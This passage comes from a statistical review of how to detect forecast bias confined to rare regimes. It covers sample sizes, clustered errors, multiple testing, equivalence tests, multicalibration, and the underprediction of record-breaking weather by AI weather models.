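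The formula assumes that the evaluator knows σ. Estimating σ from the same few cases raises the critical value, so detecting a bias of 0.5 takes 34 cases instead of 32. In the earlier example of 100 inflation forecasts, the bias in turmoil was −0.9 and the errors had a standard deviation of 1. For a bias of that size, the test has slightly over 70% power with 10 turmoil cases and 80% with 12.

The standard deviation must also be that of the errors within the regime. Errors usually vary more in turmoil, which makes a bias harder to detect. If their standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, a bias of −0.9 is 0.3 standard deviations, and the evaluator needs 88 turmoil cases.

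Fossati (2017), in *Testing for State-Dependent Predictive Ability*, shows how much the choice of group matters when comparing two forecasters. Fossati simulated 124 quarterly forecasts using the actual dates of US recessions, which covered 14 of the quarters. One forecaster's average squared error was 0.18 lower in expansions, and the other's was 2.22 lower in recessions. Both differences were highly significant, but the difference over all 124 quarters was 0.09, well within the range of chance. Detecting an average difference that small would take about 870 forecasts, even if the differences in squared error were independent from quarter to quarter. Over 1,000 repetitions of the simulation, tests based on the average over all quarters had no power.

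### Probabilities of rare events

For yes-or-no events, suppose the forecaster states a probability p₀ and the true probability is p₁. The spread of the observed frequency depends on the probability itself, so the two standard deviations differ:

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

An evaluator needs about 230 questions to detect that a forecaster states 5% when the true probability is 1.5%. Detecting a stated 1% when the true probability is 2% takes about 980 questions, and detecting the reverse takes about 1,280.

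This formula treats the number of events as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when the evaluator expects fewer than about ten. Exact binomial probabilities are easy to compute and sometimes give a very different answer. For example, a two-sided test at the 5% level usually rejects a forecast as too high only if the probability of so few events is at most 2.5%. If a forecaster correctly states 5% for each question, the probability of no events in 71 questions is still above 2.5%. The test therefore needs at least 72 questions to be able to show that a stated 5% is too high. For a stated 1%, it needs at least 368.

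Murphy's forecasting system never submits a probability below 2%. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect this limit using events with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The normal-approximation formula gives a required sample of about 250 questions, but an exact test has 83% power with 183.

Adding questions can reduce the power of an exact test, because the number of events is always a whole number. If the forecaster states 5% and the true probability is 1.5%, the power is 81% with 202 questions, 74% with 229 and 86% with 231. With 202 or 229 questions, the test rejects if there are four events or fewer, but so few events are less likely with 229. With 231 questions, the test also rejects if there are five events.

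### Cases that share a shock

So far we have assumed that errors are independent. Errors on unusual cases often aren't, because a single crisis can produce dozens of these cases. If a forecaster doesn't predict a bank failure, that failure will probably affect its errors on share prices, interest rates and unemployment together.

Suppose the cases come in groups of m, each affected by one shock, and any two errors in the same group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean error is then

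(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. With 25 questions from each of four shocks and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 100 questions are about as informative as 17 independent ones.

Writing more questions about the same four shocks hardly helps. A thousand of them would count as 19.7 independent questions, and no number would count as more than 4/0.2 = 20. A hundred questions spread over 50 shocks would count as 83.

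An evaluator who treated the 100 questions as independent would expect to detect a bias of half a standard deviation almost every time. But the test would also flag an unbiased forecaster as biased 42% of the time. A valid test could compare the four group averages with zero, but it is hard to estimate their spread from only four numbers, and the test would detect the same bias only about 30% of the time.

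Miller's results for LLM benchmarks show that this problem can be large in practice. The evaluator can allow for shared content with *clustered* standard errors, which add up the products of the errors within each group. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions counted as only about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, and the 2,500 questions counted as about 710. These benchmarks measure correct answers rather than forecasts, and the correlation between forecast errors could be lower or higher. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such calculations.

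Fossati's second example has the same weakness. It compares two models' forecasts of US economic growth over 96 quarters, 14 of them in recession. One model was significantly better in the recessions, but the 14 quarters came from only three recessions. Fossati traces the result to two of those recessions and four observations.

Overlapping forecast horizons also reduce the information in a sample. If one shock has the same effect on four successive errors in a bank's four-quarter forecasts, the design effect is 4. The 26 four-quarter forecasts in the Bank of Korea study would then be equivalent to six or seven independent forecasts. If shocks fade over time, less information is lost.

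Running an LLM several times on each question averages out randomness in its answers but adds no new cases. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The gain is usually smaller for forecast errors, because much of the noise comes from the outcome, which happened only once.

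### The price of searching

An evaluator who does not know where the regime begins will need more cases. The threshold search by Odendahl and colleagues typically keeps at least 15% of cases on each side of each threshold it tries. If only the top 5% of cases are biased, by 0.5 standard deviations, then two thirds of the cases above the highest threshold are unbiased, and the average bias in that group is about 0.17 standard deviations. Detecting it takes about 1,900 forecasts in total, three times as many as with the correct boundary. A search also requires a higher critical value, which increases the number further.

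Odendahl and colleagues give a real example of such dilution. They compared two models' forecasts of US industrial production over 587 months, using an index of financial conditions as the state variable. Values above zero mean tighter conditions than average, so zero is the obvious threshold. The test statistic for a difference between the models was 0.26 in the months above zero and 2.17 in the 16% of months above an estimated threshold of 0.77. The second figure overstates the evidence, because they found that threshold by searching for one that made the difference stand out.

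Testing many regimes also raises the number of cases needed in each, because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) gives the *Bonferroni correction* as the simplest remedy. It divides the size by the number of tests. With ten regimes, each test has a size of 0.5%, and detecting a bias of half a standard deviation takes 54 cases in the regime instead of 32. With 100 regimes it takes 75. The number rises slowly, but every regime tested needs that many cases, and dividing the record further leaves fewer cases in each. Valentin suggests three to ten groups as a typical compromise.

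The correction suits regimes that do not overlap. It is stricter than necessary for tests at neighbouring thresholds, where simulating the critical value loses less power.

A joint test of many state variables also needs more data. If only one of ten variables in a Wald test predicts the errors, the evaluator needs about twice as many cases as for a test of that variable alone.

### How the tests perform in simulations

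These formulas rely on large-sample approximations, which may be inaccurate for records of realistic length. Odendahl and colleagues simulated pairs of forecasters with equal expected accuracy and applied their threshold test at a nominal size of 5%. The table shows how often the test wrongly rejected equal accuracy when each forecaster's model used the latest 50 observations.

| How the test combines the thresholds | 50 forecasts | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
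|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.2% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Average favouring large values | 11.8% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Largest value | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 6.0% |

With 50 forecasts, the test raises two to three times as many false alarms as it should. The plain average is the safest choice for short records.

Odendahl and colleagues report power only as graphs, for 50, 100 and 200 forecasts. In one design, each of two forecasters was better by the same amount in half of the cases. Tests of average accuracy rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time however large the difference was, while the power of the threshold test rose quickly with the difference and with the number of forecasts. When one forecaster was better by the same amount in every case, the threshold test had almost as much power as the test of the average, even though it also searched for a threshold.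 A regime that covers half of all cases is the easiest kind to find, so these results should not be applied to one that covers 5%.

Fosten and colleagues simulated their joint test of quantile forecasts with four kinds of flawed forecaster. The first overstates how long movements in the outcome last, with a coefficient of 0.8 instead of the true 0.6. The second omits a useful variable, which the augmented test includes. The other two forecast financial returns, one with the wrong response to recent volatility and one with a mean that is 1 too high.

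| Flaw | Quantiles tested | Forecasts | Correct forecaster rejected | Flawed forecaster rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence too high | 25%, 50%, 75% | 120 / 240 / 480 | 3.7% / 5.1% / 5.5% | 79% / 97% / 100% |
| Useful variable ignored | 25%, 50%, 75% | 120 / 240 / 480 | 5.3% / 5.8% / 5.2% | 67% / 98% / 100% |
| Wrong volatility | 1%, 2.5%, 5% | 1,000 / 3,000 / 5,000 | 3.0% / 3.8% / 4.5% | 80% / 99% / 100% |
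| Mean too high | 1%, 2.5%, 5% | 1,000 / 3,000 / 5,000 | 3.0% / 3.8% / 4.5% | 91% / 100% / 100% |

The test controls false alarms, and 240 forecasts are enough for the central quantiles. For the extreme quantiles, Fosten and colleagues used records of 1,000 days or more. But all four flaws are present throughout the record, so finding a flaw that appears only in rare conditions would take much more data.

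The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the error is easy to detect. A mean that is too high by 1 is off by nearly one standard deviation of daily returns, so a test of mean errors could detect it with about ten observations. Counting breaches would also reveal it well before 1,000 days, because returns would fall below the 1% quantile several times as often as they should. The joint test still misses it in 9% of 1,000-day records, perhaps because its statistic does not allow for the extra noise in estimates at extreme quantiles.

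### Why 1% loss forecasts are hard to check

A bank's 1% value at risk should have 2.5 breaches on average in a year of 250 trading days. Suppose the true breach rate is 2%, twice what the bank claims. An exact test at the 5% level rejects the claimed rate only if there are seven or more breaches. That has a 24% chance of happening in a given year, so the bank would pass about three years in four.

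Reaching 80% power takes about 980 trading days, or nearly four years. Testing the same forecast only in a stress regime that covers 5% of days would take 78 years. Real failures under stress may be worse than a doubling, in which case the test would need fewer days. Tests that use the size of each miss, such as the quantile regression test of Gaglianone and colleagues, can also reduce the number of days needed.

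### What passing a test shows

With ten unusual cases and a true bias of half a standard deviation, the test's power is about 35%, so a biased forecaster passes about 65% of the time. An unbiased forecaster passes 95% of the time. If an evaluator initially considers bias and no bias equally likely, a pass should raise the probability of no bias only from 50% to 59%. With 32 cases, a pass would raise it to 83%.

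When power is low, statistically significant estimates also tend to be too large. If the true bias is 0.3 standard deviations and there are ten cases, an estimate must be at least 0.62 to be significant, which is about twice the true bias. Evaluators who publish only significant findings from small samples will therefore exaggerate the biases they find.

*Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022) points out that a test with calibration as its null hypothesis can reject calibration but cannot show that a model is well enough calibrated. The paper recommends a confidence band around the curve that relates stated probabilities to actual ones. For bias in a regime, the counterpart is a *confidence interval*, which for large samples is the mean error plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval contains the biases that the data have not ruled out.

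An evaluator can also calculate the *minimum detectable bias*, the smallest bias that the test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the ECB study by Granziera and colleagues, the estimated difference in bias between high and low inflation had a standard error of 0.26 points for forecasts four quarters ahead. The minimum detectable difference was therefore about 0.73 points, well above the estimate of 0.46. An evaluator who does this calculation before collecting forecasts can still decide to collect more or to test fewer regimes.

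### Showing that a bias is small

To show that a forecaster is good enough, the evaluator has to reverse the hypotheses and start by assuming that the bias is at least Δ in size, where Δ is the largest bias a user could accept. This is called an *equivalence test*. The evaluator rejects the assumption if the 90% confidence interval for the bias lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the evaluator tests each limit separately at the 5% level. The table shows both kinds of test for two forecasters with the same estimated bias, assuming the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and Δ = 0.25.

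| | 10 unusual cases | 400 unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated bias | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.72 to +0.52 | −0.198 to −0.002 |
| Ordinary test of zero bias | Passes | Fails |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.62 to +0.42 | −0.18 to −0.02 |
| Bias shown to be below 0.25 | No | Yes |

An ordinary test for bias can fail a forecaster whose long record shows that its bias is small, while passing one with too few cases to judge. An equivalence test requires evidence that any bias is small, so a forecaster with a short record is less likely to pass.

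If a forecaster has no bias, an equivalence test with limit Δ needs 8.56/Δ² cases for 80% power. That is 35 cases for Δ = 0.5 and 137 for Δ = 0.25. A small true bias increases the number needed. With a bias of 0.25 and Δ = 0.5, it rises from 35 to about 99.

Valentin borrows the idea of a tolerance from equivalence testing for a different reason. With enough data, an ordinary test rejects every imperfect forecaster, including those whose faults do not matter in practice. Valentin therefore accepts forecast ranges whose coverage is slightly off, typically by 1 to 5 percentage points. The tolerance solves the problem with very large samples but not with small ones, because the null hypothesis is still that the forecaster is acceptable. With ten cases and a tolerance of 5 points, Valentin's one-sided test can pass a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain only five of the outcomes. The one-sided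 test is also designed to ignore errors in the mean, so it is unsuitable for finding a hidden bias.

*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes a test that reverses the usual null and alternative hypotheses, so an evaluator can conclude that deviations from calibration are limited.

### Borrowing data from other regimes

If an evaluator cannot collect more unusual cases, it may help to pool forecasts made under similar conditions for several countries or variables. The standard errors then need to allow for shocks that affect those countries or variables together. Pooling also assumes that the bias is similar across the group.

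*Shrinkage* is a compromise between pooling all regimes and treating each one separately. The evaluator estimates the bias in a regime as

w × (mean error in the regime) + (1 − w) × (mean error over all regimes),

with

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ² is the variance of the true biases across regimes. To estimate τ², the evaluator takes the variance of the observed regime means and subtracts the part that chance would produce. Suppose each regime has ten cases, errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the regime means have a variance of 0.19. Chance accounts for 1/10 = 0.10 of that, which leaves τ² = 0.09 and w = 0.47. An observed mean error of −0.9 then becomes an estimate of about −0.43 if the overall mean is zero. Averaged over all regimes, shrinkage halves the expected squared error of the estimates in this example.

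Shrinkage improves estimates only on average, and it does worst when one regime is unlike the rest. If the true bias in turmoil is −0.9, the shrunken estimate will on average be less than half that size. Shrunken estimates are useful for correcting forecasts and for deciding which regimes to study further. Users who rely on the forecasts during turmoil should also see the unshrunken mean and its confidence interval.

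## How can an evaluator find a regime that nobody named in advance?

Most of the tests described so far require the evaluator to think of a state variable. But a forecaster may be biased under conditions nobody considered, such as low volatility combined with falling bond prices. Searching many combinations of conditions can produce false positives. With 20 yes-or-no facts known at forecast time, an evaluator can form 760 groups by fixing the answers to any two of them. If the evaluator tests each group at the 5% level, an unbiased forecaster will fail about 38 of the tests by chance.

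A search that can define groups in any way will find apparent bias in almost any imperfect predictor. As Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, one can simply collect the cases the predictor got wrong and call them a group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a mayor who complains that the forecasts for her city's sunny days were too pessimistic, although nobody could have told those days from the rainy ones in advance. A search, like any other test for bias, should therefore use only groups defined by information available at forecast time.

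### Clustering market conditions

An evaluator can let an algorithm sort past conditions into a few types and then measure the bias in each. Chagas, Bento and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting*, did this for 16 models that forecast *realised volatility*, a measure of how much a price actually moved, mainly over the next five days. Their daily data run from May 2021 to March 2026 and cover seven assets: bitcoin, ether, three funds that track US share indices, a gold fund and an oil fund. The audit works as follows:

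1. They split each asset's record by date, with the first 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing.
2. A neural network turns each 64-day window of returns, volatility, trading volume and other indicators into 64 numbers, so that similar market histories get similar numbers.
3. For each asset, an algorithm called K-means sorts the training windows into three clusters around three central points.
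4. They label the clusters calm, intermediate and stress, according to volatility, price falls and other signs of stress in the training data.
5. Each test window joins the cluster with the nearest central point, and they compute each model's mean error in each regime.

The method forms the regimes without using the forecast errors, so it does not search for bias and needs only three tests per model. Chagas and colleagues compute the confidence intervals with a *block bootstrap*, which resamples blocks of the record, as in the joint test of quantile forecasts. They use ten-day blocks and 500 repetitions.

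The table shows six of the models. LSTM is a neural network that reads a series step by step, HAR-RV is a standard regression on past volatility, and ElasticNet is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients. RandomForest averages many decision trees. The last two are transformers, the type of neural network used in LLMs.

| Model | Root mean squared error | Overall bias | Largest regime bias | 95% interval | Regime |
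|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.025 | +0.003 | +0.006 | +0.001 to +0.010 | Intermediate |
| HAR-RV | 0.026 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.006 to +0.004 | Stress |
| ElasticNet | 0.026 | +0.002 | +0.002 | −0.003 to +0.008 | Intermediate |
| RandomForest | 0.027 | +0.001 | −0.003 | −0.005 to 0.000 | Calm |
| iTransformer | 0.034 | +0.005 | −0.014 | −0.018 to −0.010 | Calm |
| PatchTST | 0.036 | 0.000 | −0.014 | −0.024 to −0.006 | Calm |

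A positive bias means that the forecasts were too low.

PatchTST had a hidden bias. Its errors averaged zero over all cases, but in calm markets its forecasts were too high by 0.014, more than half the average volatility in that regime. LSTM had the lowest root mean squared error, but it ranked lower when Chagas and colleagues compared models by their largest regime bias relative to their overall bias and typical error. ElasticNet ranked first on that measure.

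They report intervals for 15 of the models. In six, the interval for the largest regime bias excludes zero. Five of these forecast too much volatility in calm markets, and the sixth, LSTM, forecast too little in intermediate ones. None of the six had its largest bias in stress, where it would worry a risk manager most. That is weak reassurance, because errors vary more in stress, so bias is harder to detect there. HAR-RV's interval in stress is 0.010 wide, twice the width of RandomForest's in calm markets.

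Across the 45 combinations of model and regime, 11 intervals exclude zero, compared with about two expected by chance alone. Chagas and colleagues describe no correction for multiple tests. Chance is unlikely to explain all 11, but these findings are not independent because every model was tested on the same outcomes.

The test period is also short, at under nine months. It contains 1,095 daily cases, but the seven assets often move together, and a period that short can include only a handful of separate market shocks. The "stress" regime was slightly less volatile than the intermediate one (0.0473 against 0.0492), partly because cryptocurrencies made up 66% of intermediate cases but only 43% of stress cases.

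To study underprediction of extremes, Chagas and colleagues used a loss that penalizes forecasts more heavily when they are too low and gives extra weight to the top tenth of volatility outcomes. The two transformers did worst, at 0.020 and 0.021, against 0.012 for LSTM and HAR-RV. They conclude that the transformers respond too weakly to extremes. But this loss weights cases by their outcome, so it can favor a model that forecasts high volatility too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A simple baseline built on recent volatility also scored 0.012, although it ranked 13th of 16 on root mean squared error. Weighting cases by volatility at forecast time would avoid the problem.

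A more general weakness of clustering is that it finds common types of conditions, which may not be the ones in which a forecaster fails. If the bias affects only a small part of the stress cluster, the other cases dilute it. Clustering also assigns a market unlike anything in the training data to the nearest existing cluster.

### Searching for biased groups

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in work on fairness, targets the errors directly. It requires calibration in every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. For every group S and every forecast value v,

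|E[e | case in S, forecast = v]| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow exceptions for very small sets of cases. With α = 0, this is the condition E[h × e] = 0 from the conditional-rationality tests, with a separate h for each combination of group and forecast value.

Their algorithm looks for a combination whose mean error exceeds the tolerance, adds that error to the forecasts concerned, and searches again. In the town from earlier, it rains on 28% of winter days and 4% of other days, and the service always announces 10%. If the collection contains "winter" and "all days", the algorithm finds a mean error of +0.18 in winter and raises those forecasts to 28%. The days still forecast at 10% now have a mean error of −0.06, so the algorithm lowers those forecasts to 4%.

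Correcting one group can create bias in another that overlaps with it, but the process still ends because each correction lowers the average squared error, which cannot fall below zero. If a group covers a share π of cases and has a mean error of b, correcting it lowers the average squared error by πb². In the town, where winter is a quarter of the year, the first correction lowers it by 0.25 × 0.18² = 0.0081.

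An evaluator who only wants a diagnosis can stop after the search, because each violated group is a candidate regime. But someone still has to supply the collection of groups. The method in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) needs only a list of variables. It finds the groups by fitting decision trees, which split cases by a series of questions such as "is volatility above 20%?" Each round also gives the trees the previous round's forecast as a variable, so they can find errors that occur only at certain forecast values. The method stops when another round would worsen the loss on held-out data.

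### How much data the search needs

The required sample size depends much more on precision than on the number of groups. In the original analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, it grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. Halving the error tolerance α multiplies it by about 45.

The algorithm also reuses its data. Each correction changes which cases share a forecast value, so later checks depend on the results of earlier ones. Ordinary guarantees assume that the analyst chose the checks beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restore a guarantee with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any single case can influence the results.

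Later methods need less data. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, puts the best possible rate for finite collections of groups at about 1/ε³ cases, where ε is an error that weights each group's bias by its share of all cases. A bias of 0.1 in 5% of cases adds only 0.005 to that error, so the formula gives 1/0.005³, or 8 million cases. The formula leaves out constants and covers the worst case, so a real search may need far fewer. An evaluator who already knew the regime would need about 1,700 forecasts to detect that a stated 10% should be 20% there.

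Checking someone else's forecaster may take as many cases as training a multicalibrated one. Okoroafor gives a checking method that needs more cases when the forecaster uses more distinct values. With about 1/ε values, it needs about as many cases as the best training method. Checking can also be much harder computationally. Okoroafor proves that, for some large collections of groups, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the error unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. An evaluator with a few hundred listed groups can avoid this difficulty by checking them one by one.

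Noise is harder to avoid. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated worlds in which they could compute the exact probability of each outcome. Even these exact probabilities had a positive estimated multicalibration error, because the measure takes the largest deviation over all groups, and some groups deviate by chance. With 100 independent groups and no bias anywhere, the largest mean error in any group, in either direction, is typically 2.7 standard errors from zero.

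### When does it improve on ordinary training?

Correcting a model usually means holding back data that could have trained it. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) examines whether this is worthwhile. It proves that methods like MCGrad can achieve multicalibration if their trees are flexible enough. However, more flexible trees need more data, so the need for extra data remains.

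Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, such as census and credit records, with 10 to 20 groups in each. For simple neural networks, the algorithms did not significantly reduce the calibration error in the worst group. They helped models that were poorly calibrated initially, but *isotonic regression*, which adjusts forecasts without using groups, often did about as well. On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02.

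Tax and colleagues report larger gains on 11 tabular datasets. When they measured the error over a very large set of groups that nobody had specified, MCGrad reduced it by 56.1% on average, isotonic regression by 9.6% and the original algorithm by 1.4%. In live tests at Meta, MCGrad did better than an existing calibration method on 24 of 27 models.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression, a simple model that misses many interactions between variables, so some of the gain probably comes from adding decision trees to it. Their measure also divides each group's error by its standard error, so the 56.1% is a fall in the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, and the size of the miscalibration may have changed by a different percentage.

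Smaller studies have had similar results. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that correction usually helped, except on a dataset where the original model already had a low error. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), methods that used groups gave better confidence scores for LLM answers than standard calibration, except on one dataset that may have been too small. Most of the evidence comes from large sets of separate people, images or texts, but forecasting records are usually much shorter, and their errors are often correlated.

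### Why no record can rule out every hidden bias

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why an evaluator cannot get a useful guarantee on forecast ranges for every possible input without assumptions about how the data are generated. Suppose a method's ranges must contain the outcome 95% of the time for each exact input, whatever process generates the data. If inputs vary continuously, the exact combination in the next case has almost certainly never occurred. The data cannot rule out that outcomes behave differently at that point, so the method can meet the requirement only with ranges of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for conditional means and medians.

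Ignoring small groups does not help much. Suppose a forecaster's ranges must cover at least 95% of outcomes in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Ranges that cover 99.5% of all cases meet this requirement, because even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do meaningfully better without further assumptions. If errors follow a normal distribution, these ranges are 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges.

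It is difficult to give a useful guarantee for every possible group, but Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups. Their method calculates the range that each group requires, then gives each new case the widest range among the groups it belongs to. The collection must be simple relative to the amount of data, as measured by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. Groups of the form "inflation above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because any such group that contains the lower of two inflation rates also contains the higher.

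Other guarantees cover changes in how often conditions occur, such as crises becoming three times as common. The method in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) keeps its coverage under every such change in a chosen class, exactly for simple classes and approximately for very flexible ones. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this to changes that involve the outcomes as well as the inputs. In each case, somebody has to choose the groups or changes first, and the guarantee covers only those.

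### Guarding against false discoveries

The simplest safeguard is to find the regime in one part of the record and test it in another. Suppose an unbiased forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and an evaluator examines 200 separate groups of 50 cases each. The most extreme group will typically appear to have a bias of about 0.41, but its expected bias in new data is zero.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies this idea to forecast ranges. The evaluator trains a classifier to predict which ranges will miss the outcome, then scores it on held-out cases. If the ranges are correct in all conditions, no classifier can have a lower expected loss than always predicting the promised coverage rate. A classifier that reliably does better therefore shows that the ranges fail in some conditions, however many groupings it tried during training. For forecasts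 over time, the evaluator should split the record by date and leave a gap at least as long as the forecast horizon. Otherwise a single crisis could affect both parts, and a regime found in one would appear to be confirmed by the other.

An evaluator who tests several regimes on the same data has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, following Benjamini and Hochberg (1995). Under their rule, the evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest of m with kα/m. With 20 regimes and α = 10%, the limits are 0.5% for the smallest p-value, 1% for the next, and so on. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is within its limit, then flags the regimes with the k smallest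 p-values. The rule suits a first screening, where a few false leads do little harm.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate bounds for overlapping groups. The bounds hold for all groups at once, even if there are infinitely many. An evaluator can use them to flag groups where a model does badly and to certify groups where it does well enough.

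Finally, the evaluator should write down the candidate state variables, group definitions and minimum group size before looking at any errors. Otherwise nobody can tell how many regimes the evaluator tried. A fixed list also reduces the number of forecasts needed, because the evaluator can test on the whole record. Suppose one regime covers 5% of cases and has a bias of half a standard deviation. If it is one of five on a fixed list, a Bonferroni-corrected test needs about 930 forecasts for 80% power. An evaluator who uses half the record to search and half to test needs about 1,260, even if the search finds exactly the right regime.

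## Do AI predictive models fail in conditions they have rarely seen?

Conditions that were rare or absent in a model's training data are one suspect regime that an evaluator can identify without any search. The best evidence on whether models fail in them comes from weather forecasting. AI weather models cover the whole globe, so a single year contains many thousands of cases in which a place had weather beyond its own past range.

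Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Physics-based forecasts instead come from equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which stay the same when the weather breaks a historical record.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They counted a record whenever temperature or wind speed went beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. On land, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time counts separately, so one heatwave can produce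 many records. A first version of the paper appeared in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

Over all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, and their biases were small. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and the gap was widest at short lead times. The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and they predicted too few records of each kind. Their mean error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, and 2018 showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI forecasts behave as if capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

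A hidden bias would produce this pattern, but so would the forecaster's dilemma, because Zhang and colleagues chose these cases by outcome.

### Does a physics-based control solve the problem?

HRES did better under the same kind of selection, but this doesn't rule out the dilemma as an explanation, because HRES makes a different kind of forecast. It simulates one possible future, so its forecasts vary about as much as real weather, whereas models trained to minimise squared error forecast an average over possible futures, which varies less.

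Suppose outcomes and a forecast X are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Forecaster A reports X, and Forecaster B reports 0.8X, which is the best mean forecast given X.

| | A reports X | B reports 0.8X |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all cases | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Mean error when the outcome is 3 | +0.60 | +1.08 |
| Mean error when X is 3 | −0.60 | 0 |

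The two forecasters have the same information. B is more accurate overall and unbiased given X, yet looks worse on extreme outcomes. B's mean error there is 0.36 times the outcome, so it grows without limit as outcomes become more extreme.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues later examined forecasts for 2022 from HRES and three AI models, including the newer Aurora. The table shows their results for heat records, combining lead times from one to ten days.

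| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES missed the fewest records, partly because it forecast so many. For cold and wind, it forecast about as many records as occurred, while the AI models forecast between a tenth and a half as many. Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration. They found that the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least, and that most of the difference between models came from calibration.

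The cases in the table's third column are selected by the forecast, which avoids the dilemma. If a mean forecast is above the record and errors are symmetric, a record should follow at least half the time. If such forecasts were much too low, records would follow far more often. Records followed about half of the heat-record forecasts from Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, so there is no sign that those forecasts were too low. Records followed only 24% of Pangu-Weather's wind-record forecasts and 32% of GraphCast's, so those forecasts were, if anything, too strong. But this check cannot detect a forecast that should have exceeded the record and fell just below it.

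Zhang and colleagues made a similar check. When HRES and an operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, HRES again had smaller errors. However, *Beyond the record* shows that such rankings can depend on which dataset stands in for the true weather. It repeated the 2020 comparison for forecasts two days ahead. Even among heat records that both an AI model and HRES had correctly forecast, the AI model was more accurate when judged against ERA5, and HRES was more accurate when judged against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever dataset was used. But when an AI model and HRES had both forecast a wind record, the AI model was more accurate against ERA5.

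In their earlier paper on fair comparisons, Biegert and colleagues recalibrated all the models' forecasts by the same method before comparing them. They found that the AI models usually had more potential than physics-based ones to predict extremes. The 2020 results are therefore a good reason not to treat a single AI forecast as a worst case, but they are weak evidence that AI models are biased given what was known at forecast time.

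### AI models that forecast probabilities

Newer AI weather models produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible futures. The forecast probability of breaking a record is the share of those futures in which it is broken. ECMWF's physics-based model also has an ensemble version, so evaluators can compare its ensemble forecasts with those of the AI models.

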